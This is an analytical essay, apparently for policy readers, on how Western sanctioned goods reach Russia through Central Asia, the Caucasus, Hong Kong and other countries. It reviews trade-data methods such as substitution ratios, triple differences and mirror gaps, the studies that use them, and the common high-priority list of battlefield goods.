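Suppose a coalition country used to export $2 million of electronics a month to one of Russia's neighbours. After the controls begin, its exports of the same goods to the rest of the world grow by 10%. If exports to the neighbour had grown equally fast, they would be $2.2 million a month, but the country records $9 million.

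abnormal exports = $9m − ($2m × 1.10) = $6.8m

Suppose also that its direct exports to Russia have fallen by $60 million a month. Dividing the rise in exports to third countries by the fall in direct exports gives the substitution ratio. With only the abnormal part of the rise counted, this is:

substitution ratio = $6.8m ÷ $60m ≈ 11%

So this neighbour could have replaced at most about a ninth of the lost direct trade, provided that the $2.2 million estimate of normal demand is right. That estimate may be too low. Before the war, some firms in the neighbouring country may have bought the same electronics from a distributor in Moscow. Once that distributor lost its supply, they would have had to order directly from the coalition country. If this lawful change raised normal demand to $6 million, abnormal exports would be $3 million and the ratio 5%. The ratio could also understate the total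 replaced, because exporters may have sent more goods through other neighbours, each of which needs its own calculation.

Simola made a similar comparison for real trade, without the adjustment for growth elsewhere. EU exports of battlefield goods to Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Uzbekistan rose by 145% between the first halves of 2021 and 2023. The increase equalled about 13% of the fall in such exports to Russia. For other dual-use goods, the figure was 16%. Even if traders had sent on to Russia everything the EU sold to the seven countries, including their usual purchases, the value of European battlefield goods reaching Russia would have been 76% lower than in 2021.

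Averages conceal some much higher ratios. For spherical roller bearings, signal generators, telescopic sights and a type of multimeter, the increase in exports to the seven countries was 40–65% of the fall in exports to Russia. (Simola also uses the term "substitution ratio", but for something else: Russia's imports of a good from all countries in 2023 divided by the same figure for 2021.)

If the goods were going on to Russia, the seven countries' own exports of them to Russia should also have risen. These exports were 17 times higher in the first half of 2023 than two years earlier, though none of the seven makes much of this equipment. By value, their sales to Russia equalled 40% of their purchases from the EU, and for some integrated circuits the sales exceeded the purchases. A mark-up could account for part of that excess, but the excess also suggests that they were passing on goods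 from suppliers outside the EU.

### India, Malaysia and Estonia

India produced the sharpest spike in the KSE data. In an average month of 2023, it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3.A goods, which include discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September. August sales were 14 times the top of the 2023 range and 137 times the bottom, but the excess over the 2023 level varies much less, from $127 million to $136 million.

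Dendrinou and Nardelli (2024), in *India is now Russia's No. 2 supplier of restricted technology*, reported similar figures from US and European officials for restricted goods as a whole: over $60 million in both April and May and $95 million in July. The officials thought a main cause was the large stock of rupees Russia had earned by selling oil to India.

Risinger and colleagues see September's collapse as a sign of how powerful American threats can be. Since December 2023, the US had been able to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. In July 2024 the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent a warning to the Indian Banks' Association. Dendrinou and Nardelli, whose news organisation obtained a copy of a letter from Adeyemo that month, say it went to the Confederation of Indian Industry and warned both companies and banks. He may have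 written twice, or one account may have the wrong addressee.

The timing fits a warning that worked with a delay. Sales peaked the month after it, then fell by 95%. The peak could be because buyers had already paid for those goods. But a few large orders could produce the same pattern. A Bloomberg investigation, excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024), found that one Indian drug company exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers worth $300 million to Russia between April and August 2024. That averages $60 million a month over the same months as the spike. Shapiro's *Flagged HTS Codes Tier 1 4 E5 and Russia*, a logistics company's guide to the list, places the code for such processing units in Tier 3. If the drug company declared the servers under that code, its sales may account for much of the spike, and the end of those sales may account for much of the fall. This is an inference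 from the dates, values and code, as neither the KSE tracker nor the Bloomberg excerpt connects the servers to the spike.

Malaysia sold bearings and optical components to Russia. In the first half of 2023, according to Simola, it supplied nearly half of Russia's imports of ball bearings and almost a third of its spherical roller bearings. Malaysian sales of Tier 3.B goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025. Risinger and colleagues don't identify a cause. Some of the trade may have moved to Thailand, whose sales of CHP goods were at a record when it stopped reporting in February 2025. Without later Thai figures, the fall in Malaysia's exports is weak evidence that Russia is getting fewer bearings.

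Estonia is at the exporting end of the route. The table gives its exports of all goods in millions of euros, from Statistics Estonia data published in Dron.media's *Contrary to sanctions*.

| Destination | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 11.0 | 77.8 | 106.5 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 0.3 | 15.4 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| Armenia | 1.4 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 18.3 |

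Ursula Riimaa, the deputy head of Estonian customs, gave Dron.media two reasons for the increase. Some exporters needed new markets because carriers saw Russia as risky, and some firms in the EU were trying to get round sanctions. Her agency mapped high-risk goods and companies, and in August 2024 it began inspecting every vehicle, traveller and load leaving across the eastern border. Riimaa credits the controls with part of the later decline.

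The yearly totals only partly support her. Exports to Kazakhstan fell sharply in 2024, when full inspections were in force for just five months, then rose by 11% in 2025, the first full year of inspections. Earlier targeted checks and pressure on the Kazakh authorities may have mattered more there. The evidence that the controls worked is stronger for Kyrgyzstan, where exports fell by about €17 million in 2025. Vehicles and their parts account for roughly two thirds of that fall, and Estonian customs follows up vehicle exports after they leave. If it finds that a buyer has sent vehicles on to Russia, it stops the exporter's further deliveries until the exporter can show adequate precautions. Even so, Estonia's combined exports to the three countries in 2025 were more than seven times their 2021 level.

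### Two readings of trade through Central Asia

In June 2026 the economist Robin Brooks argued in *The Madness of EU Transshipments to Russia* (Brooks, 2026) that large-scale diversion through Kyrgyzstan was still going on. He plots the total exports that Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland record to Kyrgyzstan beside the imports that Kyrgyzstan records from each. Exports rose sharply after the invasion, and recorded imports fell far short of them. Brooks concludes that most of the goods go straight to Russia and that Kyrgyzstan is only the destination named on the invoice. He writes that Lithuania and Poland have largely stopped this trade, so Germany and Italy could too, and he calls their failure to do so a political decision.

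Three weeks later, Risinger and Hilgenstock reported "little evidence" that coalition countries had diverted their former CHP exports to Russia through the EAEU at scale. They found some increases, most often in exports to Kazakhstan. Nearly all of the increase in wireless communications equipment was in network switches and routers (code 8517 62), mainly from Sweden, the US and Latvia. The Netherlands was Russia's main supplier of this equipment before the war, but Dutch exports to the region show no similar rise.

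The two findings can both be right, because they cover different goods. Brooks counts all exports from the four countries to Kyrgyzstan, and he cites cars as one example of diversion through the wider region. The CHP list covers electronics, bearings, optics, machine tools and similar equipment, but not cars. Lithuania's exports of vehicles and parts to Kyrgyzstan rose from €13 million in 2021 to €132 million in 2023, then fell to €22 million in 2025, according to figures collected by Dron.media. That trade would appear in Brooks's totals but not in the KSE tracker. Exporters of processors may also be more careful than car dealers, since customs and banks pay the most attention to CHP goods.

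They also measure the increase against different baselines. Brooks compares exports to Kyrgyzstan with what the Kyrgyz economy could plausibly absorb, and finds an enormous rise. Risinger and Hilgenstock ask whether the EAEU took over the trade that coalition countries used to have with Russia, and an increase that is huge for Kyrgyzstan can be small compared with that trade. The first KSE tracker found somewhat more reason for suspicion. It identified Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden as countries that had depended heavily on Russian customers and were generally the most likely to redirect CHP exports to the rest of the EAEU, but noted that the amounts were not always large enough to show clearly that the goods were meant for Russia.

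Brooks has good reason to think that something other than Kyrgyz demand explains the rise in exports to Kyrgyzstan. The missing imports are harder to interpret, because he doesn't adjust them for undervaluation or for imports that Kyrgyzstan attributes to the country of origin instead of the country of dispatch. The trade figures alone can't establish his political conclusion. Part of the Lithuanian and Polish decline may also be due to traders moving their paperwork to another EU country. The deputy head of Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit told Dron.media that 80% of the breaches Latvia detects involve companies from elsewhere in the EU.

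Percentages make such disagreements worse. In the invented example, exports to the neighbour rose 350%, from $2 million to $9 million, and the increase replaced about 11% of the lost trade. A rise from $100,000 to $1 million would have been a 900% increase but would have replaced only about 1.5%.

The Kyrgyz deputy prime minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, made this objection to the percentages behind the EU's April 2026 export ban. He said some of the goods had never come to Kyrgyzstan before the war, so just 100 units now count as a hundredfold rise. He has a point about the arithmetic, and the EU could have answered it by publishing the amounts in euros. But his objection doesn't explain why a country would start importing such goods and exporting them to Russia in the same few years. The ban on network equipment also matches the one code that stands out in the KSE data.

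According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions*, Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, used the same kind of percentage when he said that EU exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Uzbekistan had grown by more than 700% since the start of the full-scale war. He also said that Uzbekistan exported just over €1.4 million of European-made machines to Russia in 2024–2025. That sum might buy a handful of large machines, which could matter to a particular factory but would hardly show in Russia's total imports.

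Brooks later applied his method to China in *The Dark Side of China's Export Boom* (2026), which compares the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2019. China's exports to Russia rose by $62 billion, from $36 billion to $98 billion. Its exports to seven of Russia's neighbours rose by $46 billion, from $20 billion to $66 billion, and Brooks treats the whole increase as goods on their way to Russia. The spike calculation would first subtract ordinary growth. If China's exports to the rest of the world had grown by half over those seven years, for instance, expected exports to the neighbours would be $30 billion, and the abnormal part would be $36 billion. The reason for a detour is also less obvious than it is for German goods, because China has not joined the export controls and its firms can sell most products to Russia directly. Some may still sell indirectly to avoid Russian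 duties or trouble with their banks.

### Why the method fails for Hong Kong, Turkey and China

The spike calculation works for Kyrgyzstan because Kyrgyzstan used to buy so little. Suppose the coalition country in the example also sells $2 billion of electronics a month to a large trading hub, and these sales normally vary by 5%, or $100 million, in either direction from month to month. Traders could send the entire $60 million of lost Russian trade through the hub, and the total would stay within its usual range.

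Hong Kong is an even larger hub. The World Bank's *Hong Kong, China Trade at a Glance* puts its 2025 goods imports at $837 billion and its exports at $756 billion. Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Exports to Russia* puts its recorded exports to Russia that year at $1.65 billion, or about 0.2% of its total exports. A 1% change in Hong Kong's imports is therefore about five times as large as its recorded exports to Russia. Mirror gaps don't help much either, because so many of the goods entering Hong Kong are bound for other places. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, left Hong Kong out of a comparison of China's export records with its partners' import records.

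Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate legitimate coalition exports of CHP goods to Hong Kong, Turkey or the UAE from those that continue to Russia. Turkey publishes its exports to Russia, which shows the second half of the route. But Turkey also has large industries, so a rise in its sales of electrical switches to Russia could come from Turkish factories, European goods in Turkish warehouses, or both. The UAE publishes neither its imports from the coalition nor its exports to Russia by product.

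The difficulty is greater with China. China buys such a large share of the coalition's CHP exports that Risinger and colleagues think re-exports to Russia would be impossible to detect in the totals. China also makes many of the same products, and its own rules allow it to sell them to Russia. A Chinese record of processors exported to Russia doesn't show whether their maker was in Shenzhen or Texas. The three quarters of Russia's reported CHP imports that come from China therefore include an unknown amount of Western goods.

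Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Hong Kong, not mainland China, took over the trade the coalition had lost in two codes, processors and controllers (8542 31) and other integrated circuits (8542 39). They think this could mean that most of the chips still come from coalition manufacturers and pass through Hong Kong. If mainland factories had been able to supply equivalents, more of the sales would probably have come from the mainland, as happened with static converters. But Hong Kong traders also handle mainland Chinese chips, so the totals don't show who made a given chip.

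## Comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned goods, and exports that never arrive

Exports to Kyrgyzstan could have risen after the invasion because its economy grew, its currency strengthened or people moved there from Russia. But there is no obvious reason why any of these changes would favour the goods that the EU had just banned from Russia. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, economists at the University of Oxford and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), therefore asked whether exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours rose faster than exports of other goods.

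The study changed considerably between versions. Usov announced the first in February 2023 in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, and wrote that trade through the neighbours might be getting round sanctions on a limited scale. That version's data ended in August 2022, according to Global Trade Review's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs*. *The Eurasian roundabout* (2023), by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, extended the data to December 2022. Their *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024) added another year and contains most of the estimates discussed here. The final version came out in the European Economic Review in 2026 under the 2023 title, according to the EBRD staff profile *Maxim Chupilkin*.

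### Three comparisons at once

By the end of 2022, EU sanctions covered at least part of 2,182 six-digit product codes. Chupilkin and colleagues class 1,063 of these as dual-use and military goods, 536 as goods for industry and transport, 570 as luxury goods and 13 as oil and gas equipment. Treating a whole code as sanctioned is imprecise, because a ban often covers only part of it. Sparkling wine counts as sanctioned, for example, although the EU banned exports of champagne but not prosecco. Some of the "sanctioned" trade would therefore have been legal even with Russia, which probably makes the measured difference between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods too small.

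The method compares how exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the sanctions, both to Russia's neighbours and to the rest of the world. Economists call this a triple difference. The figures below are invented.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods to the neighbour | $10m | $30m | ×3.0 |
| Sanctioned goods to the rest of the world | $1,000m | $1,200m | ×1.2 |
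| Other goods to the neighbour | $10m | $20m | ×2.0 |
| Other goods to the rest of the world | $1,000m | $1,000m | ×1.0 |

Exports of sanctioned goods to the neighbour grew by a factor of 3.0, while exports of the same goods elsewhere grew by a factor of 1.2, a ratio of 2.5. The same ratio for other goods is 2.0. Dividing 2.5 by 2.0 gives 1.25, so sanctioned goods rose by an extra 25%, or 0.22 in logarithms.

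With thousands of products and 84 months of data, the same calculation becomes a regression:

ln(exports) = β × (after × sanctioned × neighbour) + product–destination effect + product–month effect + destination–month effect + error

The term in brackets is 1 for a sanctioned good exported to one of the neighbours after the ban begins, and 0 otherwise. The neighbours here are Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to the EAEU with Russia. β is the extra rise, which Chupilkin and colleagues estimate separately for each type of sanctioned good and for direct exports to Russia.

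The three effects are fixed effects, constants that absorb whatever a group of observations has in common. The product–destination effect removes lasting differences in what each country buys, such as Kazakhstan's greater need for drilling equipment, along with the influence of distance and language. The product–month effect removes changes that affect a product's trade everywhere, such as a seasonal peak, a price rise or a shortage of chips. The destination–month effect removes anything that raises or lowers a country's demand for all goods in a given month, including economic growth and exchange rates.

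This last set also removes part of the diversion. If traders sent banned laptops and unbanned furniture through Bishkek to Russia in the same proportions, exports of both would rise together and β would be zero. β measures how much more exports of sanctioned goods rose than exports of unsanctioned goods, which can be much less than the total amount diverted.

The design also assumes that exports of the two groups of goods followed the same trend before the war. If exports of sanctioned goods to Kyrgyzstan had already been growing faster than those of unsanctioned goods in 2020 and 2021, β would be positive even if sanctions had changed nothing. To check this, Chupilkin and colleagues estimated the difference for each month separately, with January 2022 as the baseline, and found no clear trend before the invasion. The extra rise in exports to the three countries became statistically clear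 in April 2022, grew until the end of the summer, and then levelled off. Traders would probably need about that long to set up new routes. The absence of an earlier trend can't rule out another cause that began in the same spring.

Migration is one possible explanation, since many Russians moved to these countries in 2022 and some set up businesses there. Chupilkin and colleagues respond to this in their 2023 draft by looking at Georgia, which is outside the EAEU and received a similar influx. EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Georgia rose no more than exports of other goods did.

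A lawful change in supply is harder to rule out. If Kazakh firms lost their distributor in Moscow and began ordering directly, exports to Kazakhstan would rise for sanctioned goods in particular, and none of the fixed effects would remove this increase. But the firms would still declare the goods in Kazakhstan, so direct ordering can't easily explain exports that are missing from Kazakh import records.

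### How much trade took the detour

In their 2024 draft, Chupilkin and colleagues report that EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 20–45% relative to other goods once sanctions were in place. In the 2023 draft, they gave a single figure of about 30%. In both drafts, they treated logarithmic estimates as percentages. When converted, the 2024 estimates of 0.24 for luxury goods, 0.32 for dual-use goods and 0.43 for industrial goods are increases of 27%, 38% and 54%. In the 2023 draft, they put the extra fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia at about 80%, but their estimate of −0.785 converts to a fall of 54%.

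The result for dual-use goods is less secure than the others. The logarithmic estimate drops zeros, which make up half or more of the monthly observations, and gives a trade flow worth a few thousand dollars as much influence as one worth millions. Chupilkin and colleagues also used Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which keeps the zeros and gives large flows more weight. The extra rise is then 54% for luxury goods and 29% for industrial goods, but only about 5% for dual-use goods, too small to distinguish from zero. Many dual-use product lines did grow unusually fast, but it isn't clear that the dual-use trade as a whole outgrew trade in unsanctioned goods. This fits the KSE Institute's finding of little large-scale diversion of CHP goods through the EAEU.

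The evidence from the second leg, from the three countries to Russia, is stronger for dual-use goods. Relative to their exports of unsanctioned goods, the three countries' exports of dual-use goods to Russia grew to about three and a half times their earlier level, and both methods give nearly the same figure. The records are incomplete because they cover trade within the EAEU.

Bank checks may have held some of the trade back. Buyers of certain goods usually pay by letter of credit, which requires a bank on each side to check the customer. The extra rise in sanctioned exports to the three countries was 21% for goods that depend heavily on these letters and 55% for the rest. Chupilkin and colleagues take this as a sign that banks help to enforce sanctions. The two groups of goods may differ in other ways, but it is hard to see why migrants or growing businesses with ordinary needs would avoid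 goods that usually involve bank checks.

The table shows how EU and UK exports changed between March–December of 2017–2021 and the same months of 2022–2023, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. The amounts come from the 2024 draft.

| Type of good | To Russia | To the three countries | Substitution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | −28.3 | +1.6 | 6% |
| Industrial | −11.7 | +0.8 | 7% |
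| Luxury | −13.3 | +1.7 | 13% |
| Not sanctioned | −11.8 | +1.2 | 10% |
| All goods | −65.2 | +5.3 | 8% |

Rerouting through the three countries therefore replaced at most about a tenth of the lost trade, and less for the goods of most military interest. Unsanctioned goods were rerouted too, because many Western firms had left Russia voluntarily and payments had become difficult, so some buyers needed an intermediary even for goods that were still legal to sell to them. Russia's direct purchases from other countries mattered more in total. China's exports to Russia rose by $20.4 billion over the same period, nearly four times the increase in EU and UK exports to the three countries.

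For individual products, the detour could offset much more of the fall in exports to Russia. The substitution ratio was above 50% for more than 450 product lines in the 2024 draft, up from more than 230 a year earlier. It was around 60% for printers and porcelain tableware. For cars with large engines it was 45%, because exports to the three countries rose by $274 million, from almost nothing, while exports to Russia fell by $606 million.

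For laptops the ratio was well over 100%, so the extra exports to the three countries can't merely have replaced what the EU and UK used to sell to Russia. According to the 2023 draft, exports to the three countries rose by $115 million in 2022, while direct exports to Russia fell by only $49 million. Russian buyers may have turned to European stock after other suppliers left, or more of the laptops may have stayed in the region. A high ratio can also come from a very small amount of trade, and abnormal exports exceeded $100 million for only a handful of product lines.

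The additional trade from Western economies was a small share in aggregate but large for the intermediaries. Chupilkin and colleagues calculate that it was equivalent to 8–11% of GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022.

### Measuring what was lost in transit

In the 2024 draft, Chupilkin and colleagues use the mirror gap to test whether the goods arrived. The calculation for one product, such as network switches exported from Germany to Kyrgyzstan, goes as follows.

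1. Calculate the log gap between Kyrgyzstan's recorded imports from Germany and Germany's recorded exports to Kyrgyzstan for a year. Using whole years reduces the effect of late arrivals.
2. Subtract the usual gap for the same product and the same two countries before sanctions. This removes freight costs and lasting differences in how the two countries keep records.
3. Subtract the change in Germany's gaps with other countries for the same product and year. This removes changes on the German side, such as a new way of recording the product.
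4. Compare the result for sanctioned goods with the result for other goods going from Germany to Kyrgyzstan. This removes anything that affected all trade between the two countries that year, such as a general decline in Kyrgyz record-keeping.

From 2017 to 2021, the typical gap for the three countries was close to zero. After sanctions began, recorded imports fell by 46% relative to recorded exports, allowing for changes in other countries' records. The fall was 49% to 57% for sanctioned goods, depending on the type, and 38% for unsanctioned goods. Dividing the sanctioned figures by the unsanctioned one gives 1.3 to 1.5, which is probably the basis for the phrase "30 to 50 percent greater" used of sanctioned groups' losses in the draft's abstract. The direct comparison in step 4 gives a difference of 0.18 to 0.31 in logarithms, so recorded imports of sanctioned goods, relative to recorded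 exports, were 16% to 27% lower than if they had followed the pattern of unsanctioned goods.

The 46% is an average over product lines that counts small trades as much as large ones, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the goods by value disappeared. Kazakhstan's recorded imports from the EU were worth 92% of the EU's recorded exports to it in 2021 and 74% in 2022. Across the three countries, more than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of 2022 and 2023. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that this was about half of the abnormal exports to these countries, and *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) gives the same figure.

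The change is clear in some products. Before the war, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports of certain vehicle parts worth 89% to 110% of what the EU and UK recorded sending them. In 2022 the figure was 30%. For one group of engine parts, it fell from 95% to 17% in a single year.

The losses are also concentrated where we would expect them under this explanation. For other neutral countries bordering Russia or the EAEU, recorded imports fell by only about 7%. Trucks bound for those countries have to leave the customs union, and Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that the record made at that border deters fraud. They found no significant change for India, which trades heavily with both the EU and Russia but shares no land border with the EAEU.

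This calculation does not show where goods left their declared route. Some importers in Bishkek may have received the goods and failed to declare them, or declared them at a fraction of their value. But unloading in Russia more simply explains why the change came suddenly in 2022, was larger for sanctioned goods, and was nearly absent outside the customs union. A carrier could tell German customs that the goods were going to Kyrgyzstan and then declare them at the Russian border as imports into Russia. The goods would then appear in Russian records, which are no longer public.

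Chupilkin and colleagues also counted cases in which an EU country or the UK recorded exports and the importing country recorded nothing. These cases became about 6 percentage points more common for the three countries. The draft describes this effect as larger for dual-use goods, but the table in Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov's slides, *Lost in transit, and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, puts it about one point lower for dual-use goods than for unsanctioned ones. So although recorded imports of dual-use goods fell further short of recorded exports, these goods were not more likely to disappear from the import record entirely.

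### What changed after the transit bans

The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in its tenth sanctions package, in February 2023. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee dates the ban to March, the first full month in which it applied. In June, the EU extended the ban to goods for industry.

Chupilkin and colleagues found that in 2023 losses of dual-use goods declined relative to the trend for unsanctioned goods. They found no such decline for sanctioned industrial or luxury goods. The ban on dual-use transit explains this difference well, because a general fear of punishment should have affected all the sanctioned goods. The result for industrial goods is weak evidence about the June ban, since that ban covered them for only half the year and the data are annual.

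The monthly export figures suggest there was a wider cause as well. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries began to shrink in March 2023 for every type of good, including industrial goods that the EU had not yet barred from transit and luxury goods that neither ban covered. The decline was only somewhat larger for dual-use goods. Western governments were threatening to sanction intermediaries at the time, and traders may also have seen the first ban as a warning. The extra exports were still sizable at the end of 2023.

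Losses can also fall without a fall in diversion. A trader who can no longer unload in Russia can bring the goods to Bishkek by another route, declare them there and re-export them. This costs more, but it closes the gap between the two records. The decline in exports suggests that traders didn't fully offset the ban this way.

The EU could ban all transit through Russia, but this would also make it harder for lawful buyers in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan to get goods. Both countries are landlocked, and few land routes between Europe and Asia avoid both Russia and Iran.

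### Sanctioned goods under similar codes

An exporter can lie about the product instead of the destination. Javorcik (May 2023) gave the example of declaring an industrial X-ray machine, which the EU had banned, as a dental one, which was not banned. She also noted that European exports of pumps and compressors to Central Asia had increased substantially, although sanctions covered only some of them.

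To test whether exporters were hiding banned goods under unsanctioned codes, Chupilkin and colleagues looked at unsanctioned codes that share a four-digit heading with a sanctioned one. There were 1,379 of these "similar" codes at the end of 2022. If exporters were using them to hide banned goods, exports under these codes should have risen more than exports of unrelated goods.

The evidence was mixed in both drafts. In the 2024 version, the value of exports of similar goods to the three countries rose by an extra 5%, which is well within the margin of error. The chance that the EU and UK exported any of a given similar product to one of these countries in a given month rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for sanctioned products. But some of the new exports, such as those declared as dental X-ray machines, may be genuine rather than mislabelled sanctioned goods. Direct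 exports of similar goods to Russia fell by 21% more than those of unrelated goods, perhaps because firms stopped selling anything close to the banned list. Russian buyers therefore had reason to order the legal goods through a neighbour too.

That fall is also evidence against widespread misdeclaration. A false product code is most useful for goods shipped directly to Russia, since many sanctioned goods could go to Kyrgyzstan under their own codes if the exporter simply named a Kyrgyz buyer. If false codes had been a main method of evasion, direct exports to Russia under the similar codes should have fallen less than those of unrelated goods.

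The test carried less weight in each later version, although its results hardly changed. The 2023 draft reported "some (albeit not very strong) indication" of misdeclaration. The 2024 abstract still called misdeclaration probable, but the main text reported no sign that it was important in aggregate. By 2025, the abstracts of both *The Eurasian Roundabout* and a short companion paper, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (2025), listed only trade through intermediaries and loss in transit as strategies. The evidence for loss in transit had grown with another year of data and the addition of Kazakhstan, for which detailed import data had not been available in 2023.

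An average over more than a thousand codes could still hide heavy misdeclaration in a few of them. The test also misses false prices and goods that exporters declare under a different four-digit heading. Sanctions on luxury goods often apply only above a certain price, typically €300 for clothing. After the bans, the average unit value of EU luxury goods sold to Russia fell by about a quarter compared with unsanctioned goods. Exporters may have complied by selling cheaper items, or some may have declared lower prices for the same items.

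### Military goods and recorded re-exports

Russia would have turned to new suppliers even if nobody had evaded sanctions. In *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) tried to separate this lawful shift from evasion by comparing ten "Russia-friendly" countries with 86 neutral ones, all outside the sanctions coalition. The ten are Armenia, Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Serbia, Turkey and Uzbekistan. Both groups could still trade with Russia, so if Russia were merely looking for new suppliers, exports from both should have increased.

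They used annual data for 2021–2023 and the CHP list, which came to 44 product codes after they converted it to an older version of the Harmonized System. Their outcome variable is whether a country recorded any exports of a product to a given destination in a given year. The triple difference compares friendly with neutral exporters, Russia with other destinations, and the war years with 2021.

After the invasion, the probability that a friendly country exported a given military product to Russia rose by 20 percentage points more than it did for a neutral country. For all other goods, the difference was 12 points. On the first leg of the detour, the probability that a coalition country exported a military product to a friendly country also rose, by 4.5 points more than the comparison with neutral countries would predict.

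The 20 points probably include some lawful trade. China and Turkey make many of these products, and they are much closer to Russia than most of the neutral countries, which are largely in Africa, Asia and the Americas. When Russia lost its Western suppliers, it would naturally have bought more from nearby industrial economies. Fixed effects can remove a constant advantage from being nearby, but not one that grew after the invasion.

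Recorded re-exports are a more direct measure, because the goods by definition came from another country. Of the friendly countries, only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan reported them. The probability that one of these three re-exported a military product to Russia rose by 8 percentage points more than it did for neutral countries. For other goods, the difference was 3.5 points. The 8-point figure is an average of 13.5 points for 2022 and 1.7 for 2023, and the 2023 estimate is too small to distinguish from zero.

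Scheckenhofer and colleagues say this decline may show that stricter policy worked in 2023, but warn against generalising from three small countries. Traders could also have stopped labelling sales as re-exports once such sales attracted attention. The friendly countries' lead over the neutral countries in ordinary exports of military goods to Russia shrank much less, from 22 points in 2022 to 18 in 2023, though that comparison includes seven more countries.

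The two studies seem to disagree about Georgia. Chupilkin and colleagues found no extra rise in EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Georgia, while Scheckenhofer and colleagues found more re-exports from a group of countries that includes it. Those re-exports may have come from Moldova or Uzbekistan instead, or Georgia may have re-exported goods it bought from outside Europe or before the war. The studies also use different measures. Scheckenhofer and colleagues' data count one crate of ball bearings the same as a year of steady deliveries.

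Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) later used an economic model to estimate that evasion cut Russia's loss of real income from the export controls by 22%, compared with perfect enforcement. In the model, closing five transshipment hubs would raise Russia's present loss by 22%, undoing more than three quarters of the benefit from evasion. The estimated benefit is larger than Chupilkin and colleagues' substitution ratio of under 10% might suggest, but that ratio covers only three countries and measures trade rather than income. A related paper, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner's *Escaping Protectionism*, uses individual Russian customs records, which can show routes that don't appear in a country's totals.

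### From a pattern to a consignment

Both triple-difference analyses use at least hundreds of thousands of observations, so chance is unlikely to explain their main results. But each observation is a country's annual or monthly trade in a product, so the data don't identify individual firms. Chupilkin and colleagues note that Western exporters did not necessarily know where intermediaries were sending their goods.

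Suppose a German investigator finds that the Frankfurt wholesaler's switches belong to a product line in which half the exports to Kyrgyzstan are missing from the Kyrgyz record. If two firms exported equal amounts, the missing half could be all of one dishonest firm's goods or half of each firm's. The finding is a good reason to inspect the trade, but it doesn't make the wholesaler's shipment more suspicious than any other in that product line.

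Even when many exports go missing, a given shipment can be more likely to have arrived than not. The share of EU exports to Kazakhstan that appeared in Kazakhstan's import record fell from 92% to 74%, a drop worth about $2 billion, but most of the goods by value were still recorded. A missing shipment under a "sanctioned" code might also have been one that the EU allowed, like the prosecco. To settle the matter for the Frankfurt pallet, the investigator would have to ask Kyrgyz customs for the import declaration matching the German export declaration. If there was none, the pallet probably never cleared customs in Bishkek, but the buyer or the carrier might have deceived the wholesaler.

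## Tracing product codes and prices

The Frankfurt pallet would interest an investigator mainly because its product code, 8517 62, which covers network switches, is on the CHP list. According to the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), Commission staff and their American, British and Japanese counterparts identified banned goods in Russian military equipment from the battlefield in Ukraine, including Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, Orlan-10 drones and Ka-52 helicopters. They added goods that Russia needs to develop or produce such equipment, and sorted the list's fifty codes into six groups.

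| Tier | Codes | Goods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | 8542 31, processors and controllers |
| 2 | 5 | Wireless communications, satellite navigation, passive components | 8517 62, network switches and routers |
| 3.A | 16 | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | 8541 10, diodes |
| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and optical components | 8482 10, ball bearings |
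| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | 9030 20, oscilloscopes |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and parts | 8457 10, machining centres |

BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) ranks Tier 1 chips first because precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia doesn't make them, and few companies elsewhere make them. Russia may be able to make some Tier 2 goods but prefers to buy them from the coalition. Tier 3.A goods have a broader range of suppliers.

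The ranking has little to do with trade value. The credit insurer Atradius, in *Are sanctions on strategic exports to Russia effective?* (2024), calculated that Tier 1 made up 7% of recorded CHP exports to Russia in 2023, while Tier 3.A made up 42%. If shipments of Tier 1 chips doubled, the total for the whole list would rise by only about 7%.

Results also depend on which version of the list a researcher used. BIS published 38 codes in July 2023, added seven that September, including some bearings and antennas, and added the five machine-tool codes in February 2024. Simola used the July 2023 version to estimate the fall in battlefield goods, so the estimate leaves out machine tools, the only tier in which the KSE Institute later found an increase.

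### Different chips under one code

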